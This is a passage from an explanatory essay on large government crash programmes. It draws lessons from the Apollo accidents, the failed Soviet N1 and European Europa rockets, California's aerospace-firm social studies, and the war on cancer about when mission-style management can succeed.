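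*Moonport*, a history of the Kennedy centre, says that staff did not follow the usual procedures for hazardous tests because nobody had classed this test as hazardous. Fire and medical teams were therefore absent. Following the procedures might have helped, but it might not have saved the astronauts, because rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches and the astronauts were beyond help by then.

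Testing was probably the best way to find the danger before the Apollo 1 fire. Afterwards, investigators set fire to a full-scale model of the cabin and reproduced the accident quite closely. The same experiment a year earlier would have been very hard to ignore. NASA's test programme was enormous, but it covered only problems that engineers had thought of, and nobody had asked what would happen if the cabin caught fire on the launch pad.

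No single speciality was responsible for that question. The people in charge of the air supply chose pure oxygen partly because it was simpler to manage than a mixture. Others looked after the wiring, the cabin's fittings or the hatch, and the hazard came from the combination. The boxes of uranium on either side of the wall at Oak Ridge had posed the same kind of danger. NASA's most relevant reform was therefore to set up a flight safety office, separate from the programme office, whose staff reviewed everything from design to flight and looked for dangers that arose between specialities.

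### Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, two days into the third attempt to land on the Moon, an oxygen tank exploded in Apollo 13's service module. Kraft said in 1989 that there had been nothing wrong with the hardware and that "idiots" had mistreated it. The findings of the Apollo 13 Review Board, chaired by Edgar Cortright of NASA's Langley centre, don't support his account.

The tank's heater had switches meant to cut the power if it became too warm. The original specification of 1962 assumed the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. North American later built ground equipment that ran the heaters at 65 volts, to pressurise the tanks faster, and in February 1965 it told Beech to allow for this. Beech's new order to the switch manufacturer that July did not ask for a different switch, and neither Beech nor North American ever noticed the omission. Configuration control was meant to carry such a change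 through to every affected part, but it failed at a point two companies down the chain of suppliers.

For years the mistake did no harm because the switches never had to open at the higher voltage. Then, in March 1970, launch staff had trouble emptying one tank after a rehearsal and left its heaters on for eight hours to boil off the oxygen. The switches failed to open, and the tank overheated, damaging the wiring inside. The damaged wiring started a fire when the crew turned on a fan during the flight.

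Before launch, managers in Florida, Houston and California held many telephone calls about whether to replace the tank. *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems* describes the communication as open and nearly continuous, and the paperwork as correct. But the managers' understanding was wrong or incomplete. They thought a loose tube explained the problem, partly because they wrongly believed another tank had behaved the same way. The senior managers did not know how long the heaters had been on, and the two leading the inquiry had never heard that workers had dropped the shelf holding the tank about two inches in 1968. An earlier review had closed that incident, and later reviews covered only what had changed, which saved work but hid the tank's history.

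The explosion also made the service module's spare fuel cells useless. The module had three, any one of which could have generated enough electricity to bring the crew home. But all three needed oxygen, and both oxygen tanks sat on the same shelf, so one explosion deprived the spacecraft of oxygen, power and water. Like parallel routes, spare fuel cells are less useful when one failure can disable them all.

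James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise survived by moving into the lunar module, which supported all three for nearly four days, although engineers had designed it for two people for about two days. Its landing engine pushed both spacecraft onto a course for home.

Carbon dioxide soon became a problem, because the lunar module did not have enough canisters to remove it. The command module had plenty, but they were square and the lunar module's sockets were round. Each firm had made canisters to its own specification, and no interface document required them to be interchangeable. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter from plastic bags, cardboard, suit hoses and tape, then read the crew instructions for building it. Controllers also worked out how to charge the command module's batteries from the lunar module, through a cable that normally carried power in the other direction. This helped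 the crew restart the command module for re-entry.

Some of the rescue had been prepared in advance. The crew of Apollo 9 had fired the lunar module's engine while the two craft were joined, and planners had considered using the module as a lifeboat. Bill Tindall, who planned how to fly the missions, estimated that 80 or 90% of the work on procedures and software dealt with things going wrong. Still, an interface document describes what a part has to do, and the engineers who saved Apollo 13 needed to know what else it could do. The astronauts also survived because in 1962 NASA had chosen, largely to save weight, the only one of its three candidate routes to the Moon that used a separate lander. Apollo 8 had flown without a lander, and Kraft conceded that the same explosion on that flight would have been disastrous.

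### Whether management was the secret

Johnson credits Apollo's success mostly to systems management, the methods NASA adopted from the Air Force. In his account, a loosely organised research team became a disciplined development programme in the two years after Mueller arrived. Von Braun, who was well organised himself, asked for more flexibility.

In a 1989 discussion, Mueller himself attributed NASA's success to the ability of the individuals at its centres. The other participants also talked mostly about people. Tindall remembered that NASA gave people difficult jobs they did not know how to do and expected them to find out. The average age in Kraft's organisation in 1969 was 26. Kraft said that his colleagues were used to admitting mistakes, and that a single objection would have stopped Apollo 8.

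These memories need some correction. Mueller said he told a congressional committee every month what had gone wrong, but according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the Phillips report proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed. NASA's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not know the report existed. Apollo 13's managers spoke openly to each other but still reached the wrong decision.

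In-house expertise is harder to dismiss, because NASA needed it to judge its contractors. NASA's engineers produced their own command module design while three firms were studying the problem, and took the best ideas from each. Faget turned down an efficient hydrogen engine that Pratt & Whitney was keen to sell him. He thought it would work, but he was not confident that the crew could keep its fuel ready throughout a long mission. At Marshall, von Braun's engineers took apart every second stage that North American delivered. When Webb told them to trust American industry, one of them showed him a rag they had found inside, which a check of the documents would not have revealed. *The Program Management Concept* reports that the two sides compromised on a rule that 10% of funding would go to keeping expertise inside NASA and checking contractors.

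When the moderator asked whether money had ever been a constraint, Morris said yes and Tindall said no. Morris said they could not afford every backup they wanted, but could always pay to understand a failure. In later programmes engineers sometimes approved a part without testing it because it resembled one that had passed. *The Program Management Concept* describes cost, schedule and reliability as linked, so that if two are fixed, the third has to vary. Kennedy had fixed the schedule and the astronauts' safety depended on reliability, so the cost rose. *Chariots for Apollo* puts Apollo's funding at more than $2.5 billion in 1965 alone.

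These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because Mueller's and Phillips's methods depended on all of these factors. A review is useful only if someone in the room can recognise a bad design and the programme can pay for another test. Von Braun's weekly notes, which Johnson describes, show how a formal rule could also encourage frankness. Von Braun required a page from people two levels below him, so that the managers in between could not edit what they wrote. He added comments in the margins and sent copies of all the notes to everyone.

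The fire is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Johnson's thesis, because it happened more than three years after Mueller arrived. The investigation board reported problems of programme management and of relations between the centres and the contractor, so Eve Lichtgarn's review of Johnson's book is too generous in saying that the investigators found no flaw in the basic system of management. It is fairer to say that North American had agreed to follow Phillips's methods but hadn't, and that NASA knew this in 1965. Low's much stricter board held the first of its 90 meetings five months after the astronauts died.

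## Two rockets that failed: the Soviet N1 and Europe's Europa

Apollo had strict management, but it also had enormous funding and the world's strongest aerospace industry, so its success cannot show how much the management mattered. Two rockets of the same period are more informative. The N1 was the Soviet Union's counterpart to the Saturn V, and Europa was a satellite launcher that several European governments built together. Both programmes had able specialists and state money, but neither gave anyone enough authority over how the parts fitted together. On 3 July 1969, Moscow time, less than three weeks before American astronauts landed on the Moon, an N1 fell back onto its launch pad and exploded. Europa failed for the fourth time running on the same day.

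### The quarrel over the N1's engines

Sergei Korolev's design bureau had built the rocket that launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and in June 1960 the Soviet leadership approved his plan for a much larger one. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, reports that Korolev wanted to send people to the Moon and the planets. To win approval, he described military uses, such as battle stations in orbit, that the armed forces had never asked for. The government did not commit to a Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy did.

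The worst dispute was over propellants. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, a combination that is efficient and not poisonous, but the oxygen has to stay extremely cold. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, preferred nitrogen tetroxide and a form of hydrazine. These are toxic and less efficient, but they stay liquid at ordinary temperatures and ignite on contact, so a missile can stand fueled and ready to fire. The armed forces were ordering many such missiles, and Glushko hoped to use the same engines for them and for the moon rocket. The two men also had a painful history. During Stalin's Terror the authorities had forced each to denounce the other, and both later worked in the same prison camp for engineers.

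In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks examining the N1's design. Korolev and Glushko had given very different cost estimates, and each claimed that the Americans were moving towards his choice of propellant. The commission accepted Korolev's figures and voted unanimously for liquid oxygen. Groves had also sent reviewers to check the claims of rival physicists, but in the Soviet case Glushko refused to make the engines after the review, and nobody compelled him. Khrushchev tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed.

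Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket. Korolev had given him a contract in 1961, while Glushko was also working on engines for the N1. Pursuing both approaches was sensible, but Korolev now had only the less experienced supplier. Kuznetsov also struggled to test his engines, because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's main test site.

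Glushko kept trying to replace the N1. In the mid-1960s he and Vladimir Chelomei, another missile designer, won government money for a competing Moon rocket, though more than 500 organisations were already working on Korolev's. The government didn't drop the idea until 1968. Siddiqi explains that the commission coordinating Soviet weapons work knew missiles well but could barely judge proposals for spaceflight, and that its officials often approved several proposals for the same job for fear of offending the designers' patrons. The Manhattan Project's leaders had dropped and combined routes as well as adding them, but the Soviet leaders were slow to drop routes and never managed to combine Korolev's skills with Glushko's.

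### Four launches

The N1's first stage had 30 engines, while the Saturn V's had five. Air & Space attributes this to the Soviets' lack of experience with large first-stage engines. *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon*, a Popular Science article, adds that designers had to increase the number of engines from 24 to 30 to lift enough for a Moon mission.

A rocket with more engines is more likely to have one fail. If each engine had a hypothetical 1% chance of failing, at least one would fail on 5% of flights with five engines and on 26% of flights with 30. The designers therefore gave the N1 a control system called KORD, which monitored every engine and could shut down a faulty one, though this helped only if the fault didn't spread beyond that engine.

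The N1's managers decided not to build a stand to fire the whole first stage on the ground, so its engineers had to learn how the 30 engines behaved together from launches that ended in explosions. NASA had fired each complete stage of the Saturn V on the ground before the rocket's first launch.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight* gives the date of the first N1 launch, and daviddarling.info's *N-1* gives the timing of the later ones.

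| Launch | Time of failure | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | About a minute | A fire near the engines, after which the control system shut them all down |
| 3 July 1969 | Fell onto the pad after 18 seconds | Debris entered an engine, whose pump exploded and destroyed its neighbours |
| 27 June 1971 | 51 seconds | The rocket rolled and its controls could not stop it |
| 23 November 1972 | 107 seconds | A surge of pressure in the pipes when the six central engines shut down as planned |

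Engineers disagreed about what caused the July 1969 explosion, which also damaged KORD and wrecked the launch pad. All four failures happened while the first stage was firing. A test stand would probably have exposed some of the dangers, such as fire and pressure surges, but it might not have exposed the roll, which came partly from the way air and exhaust moved around the base of the rocket in flight.

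Siddiqi argues that the split between Korolev and Glushko doomed the project. It certainly left the engines to Kuznetsov, who had too little experience and too few test facilities, but Glushko might not have done much better. His previous attempt at a large liquid-oxygen engine with a single combustion chamber had ended in repeated explosions in the early 1950s. Kuznetsov's engines were better than the N1's record suggests. An American company bought some of those left in storage, and two of them powered a new rocket, Antares, into orbit in 2013. The next year another Antares exploded seconds after launch, and investigators traced the failure to a pump in one of its engines.

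Korolev died in 1966, before any of the launches. The government suspended the programme in 1974 and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old organisation. He immediately proposed a family of large rockets that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen.

### A rocket divided by country

Europa began as a British plan to build a satellite launcher with Blue Streak as its bottom stage, after Britain had spent £65 million on the missile and cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960. According to *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993), France wanted rocket expertise for its nuclear force, while West Germany saw a chance to return to a field that a 1954 treaty had closed to it. Italy joined late and under diplomatic pressure. In the autumn of 1961 the governments agreed to create the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), with a five-year plan costing £70 million.

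ELDO's member states divided Europa by nationality. Britain would supply the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy would build the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance stations and the Netherlands the long-range radio links for flight data, while Australia provided the launch site. NASA had also given each stage of the Saturn V to a different company, but it could direct those companies and reject their work. ELDO's central staff, the Secretariat, could neither place contracts nor direct the engineering, according to Johnson, and the member states gave it as little as possible of the technical data it needed.

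In 1961 the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi warned of "the difficulty of matching three stages and the satellite made in four different countries" and of the disputes that would follow if the parts did not fit. He wasn't neutral, because he wanted European money to go to science and Italian scientists had their own plans for working with NASA. But he was right about the problem of fit. When German and Italian engineers first connected their parts of the rocket, the joining rings had different diameters.

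The British stage flew well by itself. Every flight meant to combine working stages failed, and Johnson attributes all but one of these failures to interfaces. In one, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other as the stages separated. From outside, such a failure can look like a fault in one part. Galactic Journey, a blog written as if in the 1960s, blames the French stage for two lost flights in a row.

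Reorganisation did not stop the failures. In 1966 ministers agreed to give the Secretariat more control over the programme and set a spending ceiling of 626 million accounting units, each worth about a dollar. *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000) reports that the expected cost had reached 720 million by 1968, for a more ambitious programme than the original. Britain refused to pay more than the ceiling. When officials cut an Italian satellite project to save money, Italy demanded similar work in return. On 5 November 1971 an improved version, Europa 2, exploded two and a half minutes after its first launch. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* reports that the investigators blamed the way the parts were joined rather than the parts themselves.

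### What Europe changed

A sister organisation, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), had been doing better. It built scientific satellites, placed its own contracts and worked closely with NASA. Johnson notes that its American project manager used the first letter to ask the Europeans to start work at once on the interface between their satellite and the American rocket. SpaceNews credits ESRO with seven successful science satellites, about half the number it had planned.

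By 1972 ESRO was developing satellites in four phases. Companies first studied possible designs, then worked out one design in detail, then built and tested models, and finally made the satellite that would fly. Several groups of companies competed in the early phases, and ESRO compared their proposals before paying for the expensive work. Governments merged ESRO and ELDO into the European Space Agency in 1975. Johnson considers the American methods that the agency adapted a key reason for Europe's later success.

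National bargaining continued under the new methods. In 1973 ESRO's staff judged that one of two bids to build a communications satellite was clearly better in both price and quality. The other was weak in project management and systems engineering, the skills Europa had lacked. Member states nevertheless chose the weaker bid by six votes to three, mainly to keep that group in business, but insisted that it correct the faults without raising the price or causing a major delay. The next year, a German company's quotation for the satellite's control station rose by 55%, largely because it had brought in new subcontractors to spread the work between countries.

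Europe's next launcher, Ariane, flew successfully at its first attempt in December 1979. Its managers had a much clearer line of authority, since France paid most of the cost and the French space agency ran the project. But Ariane also had a head start on Europa. Its first stage came from Europa 3, a planned successor that was never built, according to daviddarling.info, and De Maria traces its engines to a family of French rockets that began in 1949. We therefore can't tell from Ariane how much of the improvement came from management and how much from experience.

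### Other explanations for the failures

Poor integration is only one possible reason the two rockets failed. Both programmes also had less money than Apollo and weaker industries behind them, and new rockets often explode whoever manages them.

| Explanation | N1 | Europa |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | Plausible, especially for the missing test stand | Plausible for cuts and delays, but not for mismatched parts |
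| Too little time | Explains losing the race, but not the failures of 1971 and 1972 | Weak, because Europa was not racing to meet a fixed date |
| Weaker industry | Partly true, since the Soviets lacked large engines | Partly true, especially for the German stage |
| Ordinary trouble with a new rocket | Cannot be ruled out after only four launches | Possible, but most failures occurred where parts met |

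It is hard to test whether the N1 failed for lack of money. According to Astronautix, the programme started late and was short of funds and priority. Siddiqi puts the cost at 4.5 billion roubles, which does not convert easily into dollars, and says that resources for testing Kuznetsov's engines were meagre and arrived late. Yet the same government paid for Chelomei's competing rocket. It might have been able to pay for the test stand with a larger budget, or by choosing between its designers.

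Siddiqi also mentions the Soviet atomic bomb project, which succeeded with almost unlimited resources and little internal competition. So the Soviet system could coordinate specialists, but the bomb project differed from the N1 in both money and organisation, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Europa is better evidence that integration matters, because some of its parts had worked before the engineers joined them. Blue Streak had borrowed heavily from American missile technology, and France had launched its smaller Véronique rocket 50 times. The third stage is weaker evidence, because West German industry had been out of rocketry for years and was given a technically demanding stage to build. An inexperienced firm can also make mistakes at an interface, so interface failures do not prove that a stronger Secretariat would have been enough.

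The N1 is better evidence about authority than about interfaces between organisations. Its failures all occurred within one stage, though that stage's engines, pipes and controls still had to work together. According to a list by the space journalist Anatoly Zak, three institutes shared the rocket's aerodynamics and two bureaus its flight control. Korolev had to integrate this work, but he could not command the country's best engine designer or secure the tests he needed.

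The Soviet government may also have given up too soon. Atlas began badly too, but its engineers had many more launches to learn from than the N1's four. Kuznetsov's team kept improving its engines after the N1 program ended and eventually certified them for flight.

### How often large projects succeed

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) reports that 8.5% met their initial estimates of cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, or about one in 17 of those that met both estimates. *Why big projects fail*, an article about his work by the software company Quickbase, adds that fewer than half kept to their budgets.

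Flyvbjerg's earlier estimate, in the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, was lower. About one megaproject in ten was on budget, one in ten was on schedule and one in ten delivered its benefits, so he multiplied these rates and estimated that one in a thousand did all three. This assumes that projects on budget are no more likely than others to be on time, which is doubtful because good planning should help with both. The larger database gives a success rate five times as high.

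Neither figure measures the chance that a programme like Apollo will reach its goal. Flyvbjerg counts a project as a failure if it finishes late or over budget, even if what it builds works. By his standard even the Manhattan Project failed, because it cost far more than its planners first estimated. The N1 and Europa failed in a more basic way, since neither ever put a satellite into orbit. Flyvbjerg's database also includes schools in Nepal and the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which have little in common with a crash programme to invent something. The size of any overrun depends on which estimate counts as the original, and early estimates are often little more than guesses.

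The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimates can be useful because they get worthwhile projects started, and that nobody would build anything large if they knew the true costs and difficulties beforehand. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why*, calls this theory unfounded and harmful, and describes a "survival of the unfittest" in which the worst projects get built instead of the best. The Soviet designers who exaggerated what their rockets could do and promised unrealistic timetables were competing in this way.

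In *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (2017), Flyvbjerg also warns of uniqueness bias, the tendency of planners to treat their project as unlike any other. This bias is a reason to start from the record of similar projects, even when the available comparison is poor. Starting from the Manhattan Project and Apollo alone gives a much rosier picture, because people remember those two programmes largely for having worked.

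Some invented figures show how this distorts the evidence. Suppose governments have run 100 crash programmes, of which 60 were well integrated and 40 were not. Half of each group succeeded, so integration made no difference. A historian who studies only the 50 successes will find that 30 were well integrated and may conclude that integration made them succeed. The historian would have to look at the 50 failures to discover that 30 of those were well integrated too. If the public remembers 40 of the successes and five of the failures, it will also believe that such programmes succeed 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

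Governments can make this worse by hiding their failures. The Soviet Union kept the N1 secret for two decades, and in 1974 the American newscaster Walter Cronkite told his audience that the Russians were "never in the race at all". The Soviet press first described the rocket in detail in August 1989, and even then the journalist needed a senior minister's permission. Before that, anyone comparing the two countries' lunar programmes would have had only the American one to study.

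Looking only at the N1 and Europa would create the opposite bias, because they are well-known examples of bad coordination. A fair test also needs badly coordinated programmes that worked. Siddiqi describes one possible case from the late 1960s, when Chelomei and another designer, Mikhail Yangel, fought over the contract for the next Soviet missile. Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev, could not choose between them and paid for both, which wasted billions of roubles but still gave the Soviet Union its missiles. Paying for both was possible because each bureau could produce a complete missile, whereas Korolev needed somebody else's engines to build the N1.

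## Moon-landing methods applied to cities and cancer

The N1 and Europa rockets failed, but everyone involved would have recognised success, because a rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't. Success is much harder to recognise for other government goals, such as safer streets. In the 1960s some American politicians thought that the methods of the missile and space programmes would work on these goals too. In 1965 Gaylord Nelson, a senator from Wisconsin, asked why the specialists who could put a man in space could not also keep him out of jail. California was already testing the idea.

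### California hires its rocket companies

In late 1964 and early 1965, California signed four six-month contracts with aerospace firms (Lipson 1973, *Policy Oriented Research in California State Government*), each worth about $100,000 (Weidenbaum 1969, *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets*).

| Subject | Firm | What the state asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Government information | Lockheed | A design for a statewide system for handling information, and a plan to introduce it |
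| Transport | North American Aviation | A work programme for a systems approach to basic transport problems |
| Crime | Aerojet-General | A test of whether systems engineering suits social problems, and a programme to prevent and control crime |
| Waste | Aerojet-General | An assessment of whether the systems approach suits waste management |

The state had economic reasons for choosing these firms, since California had a large defence industry and orders for large missiles had fallen in 1963 and 1964. Governor Edmund Brown suggested that the know-how that would put a man on the Moon might help Dad get to work on time. The sociologist Ida Hoos, who observed the studies first-hand from Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, thought Brown also wanted to improve his chances of re-election in 1966, when he lost to Ronald Reagan.

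Each firm delivered its report and spent more than its fee. All four studies recommended a further programme costing at least $1 million a year. By April 1969 the state had carried out none of them. Weidenbaum thinks this was partly because much of the original money had come from the federal government.

Most of what California took up was record-keeping. In December 1965 Brown created the Joint Council on Technology and the Administration of Justice, whose members came from the police, the courts, the probation service and other agencies. Its final report cites the crime and information studies as evidence that a shared computer system was feasible and necessary. The council made such a system its first priority, and in June 1967 Lockheed, one of 14 bidders, began an 18-month contract to design it. The state had asked how to prevent crime, but it mainly pursued a better way to track offenders.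 It would probably have computerised its records anyway. It had bought its first data-processing equipment in 1956, according to California State Archives' *Inventory of the Intergovernmental Board on Electronic Data Processing Records* (2009).

Aviation Week (1966) reported that California's aerospace companies were waiting, some impatiently, to see whether the experiment would open a major new market. The market it opened was modest, but the firms benefited. Weidenbaum reports that the state's $440,000 of spending on the studies and related advice brought in about $1 million of federal money for five more studies, most of which went to defence and space firms.

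### Hoos's objections

Hoos found the studies very uneven. In *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967), she attributes this partly to the staff's limited knowledge of the subjects they studied. Sanitary engineers could deal confidently with some aspects of waste, and highway engineers had relevant experience of transport. In other fields, the firms gave titles such as "demography specialist" to engineers who had, at best, minored in the subject at university. Many recommendations were common sense and did not come from the analysis. She remarked that no aerospace company would let ornithologists design a bomber because some of them had taken courses in aerodynamics.

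A firm could fix that problem by hiring better people, but Hoos's other objection would remain because it concerns the goals. The parts of a radar network are tangible, and engineers can identify what the network should produce. But a welfare system looks different to the administrator, the recipient and the politician, as Hoos argues in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968). An analyst who defines poverty as a failure of schools and employers will arrive at different remedies from one who defines it as a failing of the poor. Problems in health or transport are never finally solved, so a study tends to stop when the money runs out. The analyst also decides which costs and benefits to count, and may leave out those that are hard to measure. In Hoos's view, these choices can matter more than the model that follows.

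She also thought that officials valued the studies for political reasons. An agency that commissioned one showed concern about a problem and postponed any decision, which she called "the graceful non-solution of politically-grating problems". If the results were unwelcome, the agency could have a staff task force review them and then keep them confidential.

Hoos clearly enjoys her criticism and rarely says which study she means, so her charges are hard to check individually. But Weidenbaum, who is friendlier to the firms, records very similar complaints from others, including wrong data and politically naive recommendations. He also cites a researcher, John Gilmore, who judged the studies successful. A state official he cites valued them because industry had learned about the state's problems and the state about industry's abilities, which were real benefits but not the ones the contracts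 described.

Later attempts placed experts inside the governments they advised. From 1971 to 1973, according to *California four cities program, 1971*, aerospace companies lent senior engineers to the governments of Anaheim, Fresno, Pasadena and San Jose as science advisers. Each city and its company chose pilot projects together. The GAO (1975), the auditing office of the US Congress, found that the programme generally met its objectives and helped both the cities and the firms, but that the benefits were hard to measure. It added that social, political and economic factors often hinder technical solutions. California's legislature went further and set up its own research office in 1967. Unlike the aerospace firms, this office worked for the people who could pass the laws. Lipson credits its studies with leading to a major reform of mental health law and to the state's Environmental Quality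 Act of 1970.

Aerospace specialists could also do well on a narrow civilian problem. McDonnell-Douglas used its computers to plan the buildings of the St. Louis junior colleges and cut 100,000 square feet from the proposed design. The college district wanted enough classrooms at a lower cost, and anyone could check the floor plan.

### The war on cancer

The American campaign against cancer avoided much of the disagreement that troubled the California studies, because almost everyone agrees that fewer people should die of the disease. In December 1969 a citizens' committee backed by the health campaigner Mary Lasker ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. A resolution in Congress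 proposed conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. In January 1971 Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon.

Lasker's allies wanted an independent cancer agency on the model of NASA. Many medical researchers opposed this because they feared it would separate cancer research from the rest of biology. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed in December 1971, was a compromise. It kept the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health, let it send its budget request directly to the president, and authorised about $1.6 billion over three years.

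The institute then brought about 250 scientists together for a series of meetings to draw up a national plan for the campaign. It already had a planning method, the convergence technique, developed for its search for viruses that cause leukaemia. Like the PERT charts the Navy used for Polaris, the technique set out the work in order, but researchers moved to the next phase when they had established a particular result rather than on a planned date.

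Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, had already compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. An Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed the plan similarly objected that it left no room for surprises and implied that scientists already had nearly all the important ideas. In 1971 nobody could have listed the steps to a cure, because scientists did not know what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one.

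In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a gene which lets a virus cause cancer in chickens came from a normal gene in the birds' cells. This helped to shift attention from viruses to damage in people's own genes. The National Cancer Institute's large virus programme had been looking for viruses that cause cancer in people and had found few, though scientists elsewhere later identified some important ones.

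Death rates give a mixed picture of what the campaign achieved. The statistician John Bailar and his colleague Heather Gornik reported in 1997 that the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970. By the 1976 standard, the campaign had plainly failed. But the rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Some cancers that once killed nearly every patient, including the most common childhood leukaemia, are now usually curable.

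Neither figure shows the effect of the National Cancer Act, because nobody knows what the death rate would have been without it. Much of the later decline came from people giving up smoking, which began before the Act and takes decades to affect lung cancer. Earlier detection and better treatments also helped, and some of those treatments depended on research the Act paid for. Several decades of funding for biology produced a good deal of the knowledge that a crash programme could not produce in five years.

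*Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that Barack Obama's initiative to end cancer closely echoed Nixon's, and asks whether such large commitments have brought proportionate benefits.

### Missing knowledge and missing agreement

The economist Richard Nelson, who had made the case for parallel prototypes at RAND in the 1950s, published *The Moon and the Ghetto* in 1977. The title refers to a question people were asking at the time about why a country that could land on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. His answer, roughly, was that the two problems were of different kinds. Some goals are out of reach because nobody knows how to achieve them, and others because people disagree about what they want or who should pay. Better organisation alone cannot supply the missing knowledge or agreement.

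One of his cases was day care for young children. People already knew how to run a nursery, but they disagreed about whether its purpose was to let mothers work, to educate children or to reduce welfare spending. A systems engineer could design a service for any of these purposes, but the choice among them was political.

Nelson returned to the subject more than thirty years later in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), with more emphasis on knowledge. He observes that medicine has learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while methods of educating children have improved very little. In related work he traced this difference partly to how well people can test a practice and then repeat it. A vaccine that works in a trial will work in much the same way in another clinic, but a reading method that works for one teacher may not work for another, and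 researchers often cannot tell why. The 2011 essay relies on the idea of an innovation system, the network of firms, universities, government bodies and users through which new technology develops and spreads. On this view, an agency that wants faster progress has to strengthen the whole network, not just set up a project.

Nelson's two kinds of obstacle, political disagreement and missing knowledge, are hard to separate in practice. Parents and politicians argue about how to teach reading partly because the evidence is weak, and a method that clearly worked everywhere would probably settle some of the argument. Disagreement can also prevent the experiments that would produce better evidence. So a state may have to work on both obstacles at once, and a deadline helps little with either.

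### The case for social missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato defends moonshots for social goals in *Mission Economy* (2021). She thinks Apollo's most useful lesson is that a government can set a direction, accept risk and pay others to solve problems. In earlier advice to the European Commission, she proposed that missions should be bold and widely relevant, have a measurable target and a deadline, involve several disciplines and industries, and leave room for many competing solutions. She acknowledges that social missions are harder than Apollo because they require changes in behaviour, regulation and politics, and she wants citizens to help choose them.

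This answers Nelson better than repeating that the Moon landing worked. "Stop climate change" is too broad to manage, but the European Union's mission to have 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030 has a number and a date. Involving residents might also produce some of the agreement that California's engineers took for granted. And because such a mission does not depend on one design, it can continue when a project fails.

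Reviewing Mazzucato's book in the Financial Times, the economist John Kay argued that Apollo succeeded because its objective was specific, the basic science was well understood, and political support was strong enough to make overspending almost irrelevant. He thought the war on cancer had failed because scientists did not understand the disease well enough. Other economists object that Mazzucato relies on a few successes, and that firms and agencies can capture a mission and keep it going for their own benefit. The main beneficiaries of the California contracts included the firms that carried them out, which gives some support to the objection about capture.

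A target can also include a number and still be hard to measure. The European Union's cancer mission aims to improve the lives of more than three million people by 2030. Officials can count patients, but they would have to decide what qualifies as an improvement and whether the mission caused it. Mazzucato's criteria help a government notice such problems, but they cannot make a vague aim precise or supply missing science.

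### Three questions to ask about a goal

The cases suggest three questions to ask before giving a goal to a large programme of specialists.

1. Could people observe whether the programme had succeeded?
2. Do the parties whose cooperation it needs agree that this would be success?
3. Is the basic science known, so that most of the remaining work is engineering?

Apollo's goal passes on all three questions. In 1971 the goal of curing cancer had plenty of agreement but not enough science, and California's goal of controlling crime was doubtful on every count. The answers are matters of degree, though. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists knew that splitting uranium released energy and neutrons, but they had never run a chain reaction. A good score also doesn't guarantee success. The N1 and Europa rockets would have done well on all three questions, and both failed.

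Suppose a state wants to break a rival's cipher. Success is easy to observe, because unreadable messages become readable. Only the state's own agencies have to agree, since it doesn't need the rival's cooperation. Whether there is a known way to do it depends on the cipher. Since 1994 mathematicians have known how a sufficiently large quantum computer could break some of the most widely used methods of encryption, so breaking those is an enormous but fairly well-defined engineering job. For other ciphers nobody has published a practical attack, and there may not be one, so hiring more or better specialists would help much less.

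Deterring a rival suits these methods much less well. If no attack comes, the state cannot easily tell whether its threats worked or the rival never meant to attack. Allies may disagree about which actions to deter, and the rival may see the preparations as a threat. No theory of how foreign leaders make decisions is as reliable as the theory of orbits. In the Polaris program, the United States set a testable goal within this untestable one. The Navy could prove that a submerged submarine could launch a missile, but whether the missiles prevented a war is still disputed.

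Winning over a foreign public is probably the hardest of the three. Surveys can measure opinion, but officials may disagree about whether they want approval, votes or a change in the other government's policy. The outcome also depends on the people they hope to persuade, whose government may be working against the project. A campaign that succeeds in one country may fail in the next, as a teaching method can. Even a project with a precise target can depend on other people's choices. In the late 1960s Litton Industries, another defence contractor, undertook to attract $60 million of outside investment to Crete and the western Peloponnese within two years. Weidenbaum expected it to miss the target, partly because of the Greek regime's poor reputation abroad.

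## Operation Warp Speed: what sets the pace of a crash programme

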